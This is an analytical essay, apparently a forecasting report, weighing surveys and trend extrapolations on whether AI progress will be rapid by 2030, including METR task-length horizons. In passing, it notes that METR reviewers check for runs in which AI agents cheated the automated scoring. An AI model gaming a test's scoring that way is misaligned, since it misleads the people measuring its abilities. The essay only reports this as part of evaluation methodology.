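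Company leaders know things that most of LEAP's experts don't, such as how their unreleased models perform and how much those models help their own researchers. They also raise large sums from investors who have to believe that such systems are coming. Outsiders can't tell how much of the leaders' confidence comes from inside knowledge and how much from the need to raise money. Inside knowledge doesn't seem to settle the question, since Hassabis has as much of it as Amodei and is less sure. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher with no such company to finance, put AGI about ten years away, according to TechBullion.

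### Shorter timelines in November 2026

The most recent forecasts, from people who study AI risk, are much more alarming than any of the surveys. METR's report of 5 November on the pace of progress at Anthropic prompted many of these forecasters to predict earlier dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects several reactions. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, now thinks the runaway improvement he described will probably happen in 2027 after all. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that some of the evidence, taken naively, implies AI far beyond human ability within a year. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government.

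In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the odds that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at less than 50%, though not far below. He would be surprised if nothing close to that happened by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development down. He also thought some people were overreacting by treating 2027 as the expected date rather than a possible one.

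An AI that automates AI research would fit the rapid scenario's description of autonomous researchers in one field, and these forecasters generally expect the other fields to follow quickly. If they are right, 23% is far too low.

There are good reasons not to accept their numbers in full. The forecasters belong to a small circle whose members read and persuade one another, so their similar forecasts are not independent evidence. According to Mother Jones, most people even in that circle think the extreme dangers are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. The report that influenced them is also hard to check because Anthropic removed its most important data, saying competitors could use them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

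The surveys, by contrast, were done too early to take account of the METR report or most of what AI systems did in 2026. LEAP's experts gave their odds for the rapid scenario in the summer of 2025, and Karger and colleagues stopped collecting answers in February 2026.

### Why official reports give no odds

Governments and international bodies have described similar futures more cautiously. In February 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, published four scenarios for AI up to 2030. It calls the fastest, "Progress Accelerates", plausible, and gives evidence for and against it. In June the UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, did much the same with a scenario called "Take-Off". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international group of experts, also treats a slowdown, steady progress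 and a sharp acceleration as plausible paths to 2030. None of these reports gives a percentage probability for the fast scenario.

The OECD judges that the available evidence cannot rule out any of its four scenarios. Evidence can count heavily against a scenario without ruling it out, so someone who thinks the fast scenario has a 5% chance can agree with the OECD as readily as someone who thinks it has a 60% chance. The OECD's judgement also does not imply that the four scenarios are equally likely.

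These bodies call the scenario plausible, so they can no longer treat it as science fiction, and a government that accepts their reports should be able to say what it would do if the scenario came true. Anyone who thinks the rapid scenario is impossible by 2030, like the LEAP panelist who called it "unhinged", disagrees with these bodies.

Such reports omit probabilities partly because of their purpose. Planners use scenarios to test a policy against several futures, which need to be varied and credible, but their exact odds matter less. A percentage would also be hard to defend, because there is no settled method for calculating one. An official figure would have to rest on the judgement of selected experts, as LEAP's does, and an organisation that speaks for many governments would need all those governments to accept it. Readers would also be likely to quote the number and forget the reasons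 for it.

Calling the fast scenario plausible without giving odds, however, does not help a government decide how much to spend on preparing for it. Suppose that preparing costs £1 billion and would prevent £10 billion of damage if the scenario happened. The preparation is worth paying for if the odds are above 10%. At the 20% that LEAP's median expert gave, the spending is clearly justified, but at least a quarter of the superforecasters in each survey gave 5% or less, which would mean the money is better spent elsewhere.

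## What the survey numbers measure, and how such forecasts have fared

LEAP's 23% is an average guess of the share of the panel's vote that the rapid scenario will get in December 2030. It is not the probability of rapid progress, which is what most readers want to know. Even a direct estimate of that probability would be of little use if panels like this one usually misjudge AI.

### Vote shares and probabilities

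Suppose a crowd watches a coin toss. The probability of heads is 50%, but the share of the crowd who will report heads is close to either 0% or 100%. Anyone who predicts that half the crowd will report heads is sure to be wrong.

Election forecasts have the same gap. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Probabilistic Forecasting Can Mislead Voters About Certainty of Election Outcomes*, forecasters in 2016 projected that Hillary Clinton would win 56–60% of the electoral college vote and gave her a 70–99% chance of becoming president. Barnfield et al. point out that converting a projected share into a chance of winning with any precision requires knowing how far the real share is likely to stray from the estimate.

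In LEAP's case, let $p$ be a panelist's probability that progress will be rapid, $a$ the share of the panel she expects to pick "rapid" if it is, and $b$ the share she expects to pick it anyway if it is not. Then

$$\text{expected share} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b.$$

If she thinks her colleagues are good judges, with $a$ at 90% and $b$ at 5%, an answer of 23% means she gives rapid progress a 21% chance. If she thinks they are easily impressed, with $a$ at 80% and $b$ at 15%, the same answer means she gives it a 12% chance. If she expects many of them to deny rapid progress even when it has happened, with $a$ at 60% and $b$ at 5%, it means she gives it a 33% chance.

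The best answer also depends on the scoring rule, though few people would work it out in the middle of a survey. LEAP scores this question by squared error, which rewards answering with the expected share, meaning the average of the possible shares weighted by their probabilities. If it used absolute error, the first of these panelists would do best to answer 5%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

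### The dispute over the wording

In November 2025, within days of the first results, a reader complained on an online forum that the institute had presented predicted vote shares as probabilities. A second critic then worked through the arithmetic and argued that nobody can tell which question the respondents thought they were answering.

That is a serious problem, because even the survey's designers mixed up the questions. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues described the question as being about "whether the average LEAP panelist will say" that progress has been slow, moderate or rapid, which is neither a vote share nor the probability of the scenario. Respondents had to read three and a half pages, mostly scenario descriptions, with no reminder of the question at the end. One superforecaster on the panel later admitted that he had misread the question. If most panelists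 gave their own probabilities, the 23% is roughly a probability, and the institute's original description was more accurate than the corrected one.

A LEAP author, speaking personally, defended most of the design. The author said that three scenarios cannot cover every future, but that a longer list would tire respondents and make their answers worse. The institute can score predictions about a vote in 2030 and reward accuracy, but it has no objective way to score opinions about whether progress was rapid. The author also said the question was not designed to capture extreme outcomes and should not be the basis for views about them. Others on the team added that they trust the panel's collective judgement more than any one member's, and that one question out of 18 hardly affects the paper's main findings.

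These points are reasonable for the survey as a whole but help less with the 23%, the figure people are most likely to quote. The institute accepted the main criticism, and its paper and launch announcement now give the 23% as a predicted share of panelists. The second critic had suggested asking for both the probability and the vote share, which would have met both needs but made the survey slightly longer.

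Karger and colleagues instead asked for the probability that each scenario would be the one that a panel of experts picks most often. They therefore had more justification for writing of a "14% chance" in their summary, though it is still a chance of winning a vote. A scenario can get many votes without coming first, so a panelist who felt certain that the panel would split 28% slow, 49% moderate and 23% rapid should have given the rapid scenario no chance of coming first.

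If people paid attention to the new wording, it should therefore have lowered the numbers. In February 2026 LEAP gave its own panel a shortened version of the Karger survey, presumably with the new wording. The median expert gave the rapid scenario 20%, and the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 10% to 30%, both unchanged from the summer of 2025. The simplest explanation is that most experts gave their own probability of rapid progress both times. They may also have come to expect faster progress, with the new wording hiding the change. The middle half of superforecasters' answers did rise, from 5–19% to 10–28%.

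If both surveys used the same wording, wording cannot explain why the median economist gave the rapid scenario 20% in LEAP but 10% in the Karger survey. The surveys are also not fully independent, because Karger and colleagues showed their respondents LEAP's preliminary averages, including 22% for the rapid scenario, before they answered. That would normally pull answers towards LEAP's, which makes the lower figure more surprising.

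### What counts as the best match

The panelists of 2030 will have to choose whichever of three scenarios fits best, with no option for "none of these". They could pick the rapid scenario even if parts of it had not come true, and would have to pick it if AI went far beyond the description. Likewise, they would have to pick the slow scenario if AI stopped improving altogether. The 23% is the chance that the rapid scenario will fit best. The chance that AI will write a prize-winning novel, run a film studio and also repair the plumbing by 2030 must be lower.

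The forum reader mainly objected to the slow scenario, which already includes household robots. The reader put the chance of AI reaching even that level by 2030 at well under one in a thousand. The reader argued that presenting it as the slowest option leads respondents to treat a great deal of progress as the minimum, which raises all their estimates.

Some respondents had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. Murphy and colleagues leaned towards this view too, since they first summarised the scenario as progress that would "plateau at close-to-current levels". When people disagree this much about what AI can already do, the same percentage can reflect very different expectations. The institute had tested a version of the question that described current AI, but left out the description to keep the survey short.

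By late 2026, each side is partly right. AI has probably reached or nearly reached the slow scenario's standard for software, which is to complete about half of all eight-hour freelance jobs. The length of task it can complete 80% of the time passed three hours in May, and the length it can complete half the time is always longer. But Metaculus users, in a forecast the forum reader cited, did not expect a reliable general-purpose household robot until 2032.

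### How far the format can move an answer

The strongest evidence that format matters comes from the Forecasting Research Institute itself, which asked people in a survey published in 2023 how likely humanity is to go extinct by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in per cent, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given the odds of events such as a lightning strike for comparison.

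An effect of that size can change this forecast only slightly, though it would make most forecasts meaningless. It arises because people who think something is almost impossible tend to write 1% or 5% when asked for a percentage, and rarely 0.00001%. A quarter of LEAP's experts gave the rapid scenario a probability of 10% or less. Even if all of them meant zero, correcting their answers would lower the panel's average by at most 2.5 percentage points. The effect could distort the institute's forecasts of AI catastrophes far more, because the median answers there are often 1% or 2%.

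The pull towards an even split, with 33% for each scenario, could matter more because it can affect everyone on the panel. LEAP's author accepted that framing could be influencing the answers. Another commenter saw no sign of this in the results, but the forum reader replied that answers to one version of a question can never reveal such an effect. AI researchers gave dates nearly 70 years apart for automating all tasks and all occupations, and the gap was found only because the survey asked about both. LEAP has begun to test alternative wordings. Until it publishes the results, it seems sensible to read the 23% as a probability between 10% and 35%.

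### LEAP's forecasts so far

The panel has also made forecasts that nobody needs to interpret. The table compares four of them with events.

| Subject | Median expert forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 | 75% by 2030 | 97.6% on the harder Tier 4 in September 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially helps to | 20% chance by 2030 | The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |
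| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that might take a doctoral student days. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to score 90% or more on the first three tiers by 2030. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, which the forecast did not cover. A system that solves nearly all of the hardest problems has almost certainly passed 75% on the easier tiers. The median expert had expected that progress to take five years, and it took little more than one.

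The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics. Only one had been solved by August and September 2025, when 277 experts answered questions on AI in science for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Their median estimate of the chance that one would be solved with AI by 2040 was 60%, but a quarter said more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

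One such success does not prove the panel wrong, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. The early timing is harder to reconcile with the forecast. If the probability is spread evenly over the years to 2030, a 20% chance for the whole period means a chance of between 4% and 5% for the first 14 months. Most panelists probably thought success was more likely in the later years, which would make the figure even lower.

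When the survey opened on 20 April, METR's longest time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to slightly more than double by December. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that less than three weeks later, while people were still answering, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's forecast of 3 hours, and the horizon needed to grow only another 10% by the end of the year to exceed the experts' forecast.

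The coding result is less impressive than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the test had only 15 problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* presents the result as a sign that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the forecast for 2030 almost at once. GPT-5.2 solved five problems, while the four best earlier models had solved one each. Those four had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2's total was only two higher than their combined total.

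All four forecasts were too low or look likely to be. This pattern is partly a result of checking them early. If experts expected AI to reach a level in 2030 and it does so in 2026, their forecast was too cautious, but if AI is going to miss that level, nobody will know until 2030. An early count therefore finds underestimates first, so a fair test needs questions whose dates have already passed.

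### Forecasts whose dates have passed

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Of those 38, three were about AI scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and a fourth was about AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard it reached in July 2025.

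Specialists had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. The medal surprised both groups most, since specialists had thought it 8.6% likely by then and superforecasters 2.3%. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the superforecasters' larger errors on AI do not reflect a general lack of skill. Those errors are a mild reason to prefer the experts' 23% for the rapid scenario to the superforecasters' 14%.

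Neither group's individual forecasts beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not clearly beat extending the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, so their success may not carry over to AI in a period of sudden change.

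In the other useful test, 421 people answered a survey around the end of 2024 about what AI would achieve in 2025, and Epoch AI later compared their answers with the results. Most respondents were early in an AI career, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They expected much faster progress than LEAP's panel did.

| Subject | Level when they answered | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
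|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
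| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two forecasts of test scores were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. On average, a group that expected very fast progress made good short-term predictions. Some of these became easier when OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, which made 40% clearly achievable.

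Revenue was the biggest surprise. The starting figure was out of date, but even with the correct one, the growth rates respondents expected would have produced at most about $19 billion. They expected AI to do well on tests but underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

### When AI came later than forecast

Forecasts of new technology have often erred in the other direction, by expecting too much progress. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it is.

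The best-known wrong forecasts about AI have come from people selling it. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla began carrying paying passengers with no one in the driver's seat in June 2025, using a handful of cars in one city, each with an employee on board. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later he could say this was true at his own company, Anthropic, but programmers at most other companies still wrote most of their own code.

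Both men were forecasting what AI would do in the real world, where a car has to handle every street and a programming tool has to work for every company. Most of the underestimates concern tests, where someone has already set the problem and decided what counts as a right answer. This difference fits the record better than a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate AI, although the revenue figures are an exception.

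### From test scores to the whole scenario

If experts have repeatedly underestimated how well AI would do on tests of mathematics and programming, it is fair to infer that the parts of the rapid scenario that resemble those tests are likelier than they think. The scenario's claims about software engineers, for example, depend on skills that AI has gained faster than most forecasts predicted. An expert who gave the scenario 10% because she doubted that AI could do original mathematics by 2030 now has a good reason to raise her estimate.

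The inference is weaker for the rest. Epoch AI notes that even RE-Bench, which METR designed to measure AI research, consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code. Superforecasters have made a similar point about their own field. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat a superforecaster baseline on the ForecastBench test by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many of those who gave early dates also wrote that such a result would mean little, because many of the questions were about weather, sport or share prices, where access to data counts for more than judgement, and because with enough attempts some AI system would eventually get a lucky score.

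Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in playing down their rivals. Its *Not So Fast* raised the same objection when the institute reported that an AI system led on questions taken from public forecasting sites. Good Judgment may have been right about the test's flaws and still underestimated AI, which has since matched the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The objection now applies mainly to unusual problems with little data.

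Short-term accuracy also does not show whose long-term views deserve most trust. In the survey for 2025, respondents who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 predicted higher test scores than the others, but their forecasts were no more accurate overall. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the questions with known answers was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about the risk of human extinction. People can agree on next year's scores but disagree about how well those scores predict AI's performance on a project that lasts years.

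Whether a forecast comes true depends on its wording as well as on events. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute closed a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because the models had already been released. By contrast, the judges who vote on the rapid scenario will have a great deal of freedom, because LEAP has not told them how much weight to give to research, robots or anything else in the description.

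## Will the tasks AI can complete grow to years in length?

The software tasks that AI can complete in METR's tests are on course to reach a person-year in length between about 2028 and 2030. A similar calculation for the messier work that AI companies give their own agents puts the date at the end of 2030 or later. The date also depends heavily on how often the AI has to succeed.

### How METR measures task length

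To time its tasks, METR hires contractors with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

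An AI agent then attempts every task six times. Software scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring. Next, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% success on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,b\,(\log_2 t\,-\,\log_2 h)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs to do the task, $h$ is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time), and $b$ sets how steeply the success rate falls each time the task length doubles. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

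The 50% and 80% figures can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%.

A 50% horizon of two hours means that a model succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its success rate varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also counts only coherent tasks that people could not easily divide among themselves, so a thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as one long task.

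### The horizons so far

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's 50% horizons as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May, METR added Anthropic's Mythos preview at 16 hours.

These recent figures are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". METR warned that it could not reliably measure figures above 16 hours with the tasks it had at the time.

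Benjamin Todd later estimated the horizon from Anthropic's internal index of AI capability. He put the strongest available models at 30 to 40 hours, according to Naam's November 2026 critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. This is presumably at 50% success, since Naam's own comparisons imply roughly 6 to 9 hours at 80%.

Estimates of the doubling time for task length have fallen from METR's original figure of about seven months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. With the old tasks it would have been 109 days, so part of the apparent acceleration came from changing the test.

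### Extending the trend to a person-year

A 12-hour horizon has to double $\log_2(2{,}000/12)\approx 7.4$ times to reach 2,000 hours, or one person-year. Counting from February 2026, this takes 52 months at seven months per doubling and 30 months at four.

Progress might also speed up steadily. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, the OECD's set of four scenarios, assume in the fastest one that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes seven months, $n$ doublings take

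$$7\times\frac{1-0.9^{\,n}}{1-0.9}\ \text{months},$$

which is about 38 months for 7.4 doublings. However large $n$ becomes, the total never exceeds 70 months. Taken literally, the assumption means that AI could complete tasks of any length by the end of 2031.

The table repeats the sum for the later figures and for the 80% horizon of Mythos.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | 89 days each | 4 months each | 7 months, then 10% shorter each time | 7 months each |
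|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50%, February 2026 | 7.4 | Late 2027 | Summer 2028 | Spring 2029 | Mid-2030 |
| 16 hours at 50%, May 2026 | 7.0 | Early 2028 | Late summer 2028 | Spring 2029 | Mid-2030 |
| 35 hours at 50%, November 2026 (Todd's estimate) | 5.8 | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2028 | Summer 2029 | Spring 2030 |
| 3.1 hours at 80%, May 2026 | 9.3 | Summer 2028 | Mid-2029 | End of 2029 | Autumn 2031 |

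The newer figures hardly change the result, while the pace of doubling matters much more. Every 50% date falls before LEAP's deadline at the end of 2030. But the scenario involves research that takes years. Reaching a project that would take one person three years requires another 1.6 doublings, which adds about six months at the four-month pace and eleven at the seven-month pace. At the slower pace, even the 50% horizon would reach three years only after the deadline.

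The 80% row fits the scenario better, since LEAP requires AI to be about as reliable as a professional. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that this horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. If it keeps doubling every seven months, it would get there in early 2027. Hobbs and colleagues also look cautious now. In their "Progress Continues" scenario, AI can do many professional tasks that take a month, while the same trend would bring the 80% horizon to about four and a half working months by the end of 2030. Their evidence stopped in October 2025, before horizons jumped the following spring.

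The most aggressive forecast, *AI 2027*, has fared worse. According to Naam, it projected that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months, whereas Todd's estimate for that date is about one working week.

### Whether the pace will last

The best reason to expect further doublings is that they have continued for so long. METR found in March 2025 that an exponential curve fitted six years of data much better than a straight line, and also better than a hyperbola, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown since. It has also found that Anthropic's models now improve at about twice the old rate, largely because AI helps to build them, which is a reason to expect shorter doublings.

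If AI learns to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes, later doublings in the length of tasks it can complete should be easier than earlier ones. Going from a one-minute task to a one-hour task requires these skills, but someone who can run a six-month project probably needs few new skills to run one lasting a year. Few of METR's tasks have been long enough to test this, so it remains a plausible guess.

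*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January update, gives a reason to expect growth to slow instead. It finds that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Companies could expand this training very quickly while it used a small share of their computing power. Once that share is large, the training can grow only as fast as their total computing power, so the analysis predicts that horizon growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Hobbs and colleagues also judged that growth in this kind of training would probably slow by 2026.

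If task length went back to tripling each year, it would double every seven and a half months. Starting from Todd's 35 hours, it would still reach a person-year in mid-2030. So a moderate slowdown alone does not rule out the scenario, but it leaves almost no room for other delays.

### Too few long tasks

METR can measure an AI's time horizon only if its suite includes tasks that the AI usually fails. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this larger suite as nearly saturated.

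If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, the seven-month doubling trend reaches a person-year in early 2031, and if it was 66 hours, in late 2028. Noise in a single measurement can therefore determine whether the projected date falls before or after the 2030 deadline.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus points out that Mythos had exhausted METR's tasks only at the 50% success level, leaving plenty of room to measure success at 80% or 95%. He meant this as a criticism of people alarmed by the 16-hour result, but it also means that METR could still track progress at higher success rates, which are more relevant.

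METR has since added much longer tasks. With these included, some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This counters the suspicion that the growth appeared only because the test had too few hard tasks. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also concluded that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

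Measuring a one-year horizon the same way would be nearly impractical. At $150 an hour, one person's attempt at a 2,000-hour task would cost $300,000 and take a year. During that year, the horizon would grow more than threefold at the slower pace and eightfold at the faster one. Forecasts about year-long tasks will therefore probably keep relying on extrapolation or on people's estimates of how long the work would have taken.

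### Are the human timings good enough?

Human timings are a problem for shorter tasks too. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR took them from a very small and biased sample of its peers. People who know a project well can also be much faster than contractors who are new to it. METR accepts this and says its two-hour tasks are best compared with what a new hire could do in two hours. Naam cites an estimate that people who know the project could be as much as ten times faster.

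In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the timings matter by including failed human attempts and the uncertainty of averages based on a few people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, because a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

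If the error stays the same over time, it changes when AI can complete tasks of a given length, but not how fast that length grows. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the date by five months at the faster pace or eight at the slower. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or 13 to 23 months. Only the larger error would change the outlook for 2030 much.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the true trend is steeper than the published one.

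Each doubling of the time a task takes humans may also not make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with each doubling. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

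AI has progressed faster on longer tasks, where Fithian finds that each doubling is harder. By Lee's figures, the horizon took 21 months to grow from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40, or more than six months per doubling. It then took 14 months to grow from 40 minutes to 12 hours, or about three and a half months per doubling. Fithian's result makes this acceleration more impressive, but it cannot show how difficulty rises between a week and a year.

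### Tidy tests and real work

The most damaging objection is that METR's tasks differ from ordinary work. They are self-contained and clearly specified, and a computer can score the answers. Witkin lists further differences, most of which METR itself had pointed out. The tasks involve no other people or agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when software scored it.

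Tasks that are easy to score are also easier to train AI on. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer at once, so companies can train models heavily on problems that resemble METR's. Training models to choose a research direction is harder, because it may take months to learn whether a choice was good.

In its November update, METR tested this kind of judgement directly. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has welcomed the move towards open-ended tests, was not surprised by the results.

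OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely with the type of work. In October it was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

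Fitting METR's curve to these success rates gives a rough horizon for real work. If typical task lengths in the two groups are 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, the 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling every five months. That rate is well within the range of METR's estimates. The 80% horizon grew only from 13 minutes to 16. Agents became much better at long tasks, but the curves imply that they still failed at many short ones.

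Naam also puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, after allowing for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests, and Google's at about nine minutes. At 80% success, he estimates that the benchmark trend overstates the length of real tasks AI can complete by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google, and that the gap is widening. At 50% success, the length of real tasks seems to be growing about as fast as the benchmark trend, but from a starting point about one-sixteenth of Todd's estimate.

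Some of that gap arises because OpenAI's researchers know their own code and would finish tasks faster than METR's contractors, but much of it probably reflects real difficulty. The gap pushes back the dates for a person-year of real research work. If the 50% horizon starts at 2 hours 15 minutes and doubles every five months, it reaches a person-year in about November 2030. The 80% horizon starts at 16 minutes and would reach a person-year in early 2031 even if it doubled every four months, which is far faster than it has been growing.

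These calculations rest on two groups of tasks at one company over seven months, so the dates could be wrong by years. They still show that the first premise would not hold by 2030 if AI has to do messy real work reliably and reliability keeps improving as slowly as it did in 2026. The messiness of real work is not enough by itself to make the premise fail.

### Do other fields follow?

METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but from different starting levels. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Hobbs and colleagues, who compare horizons and growth rates by field, also find that AI can complete longer tasks than before in a range of areas, including using a computer by sight, interpreting video and handling simulated objects.

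A low starting level delays the point at which AI can do year-long tasks in a field, but doesn't rule it out. If AI's time horizon in a field is a hundred times shorter than in software and grows equally fast, it reaches a person-year 6.6 doublings later, which is 27 months at the faster pace and 46 at the slower one. On the four-month trend from Todd's estimate, software would get there in autumn 2028 and the other field in early 2031. A field with a horizon a thousand times shorter than software's would take about a year longer.

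Results on another machine-learning benchmark partly support the idea of a common trend. *WeirdML Time Horizons* finds that a single curve fits them well from June 2023 to February 2026. However, language models estimated how long the tasks would take people, and the estimates assume a researcher working without AI help, while METR let people use AI on some tasks. The growth in task length is therefore more informative than the exact lengths.

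Much slower growth is also possible. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning. Under this restriction, the 50% horizon of leading models has doubled roughly once a year since 2019, reaching about three minutes for models such as GPT-5.5. This suggests that much of the rapid growth comes from letting models reason at length, and that it may not carry over to skills that depend on quick judgement. The trend does not predict when AI will manage a long project, because models working on one would be allowed to write out their reasoning.

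### What a one-year horizon would mean

A one-year horizon on METR's tasks would establish the first premise for well-defined software work, but that would not be enough to make the scenario true. At a 50% success rate, the AI would fail about half of its attempts at such tasks, and someone would still have to identify the failures. As with GPT-5, the AI might always succeed at some kinds of year-long project and never at others.

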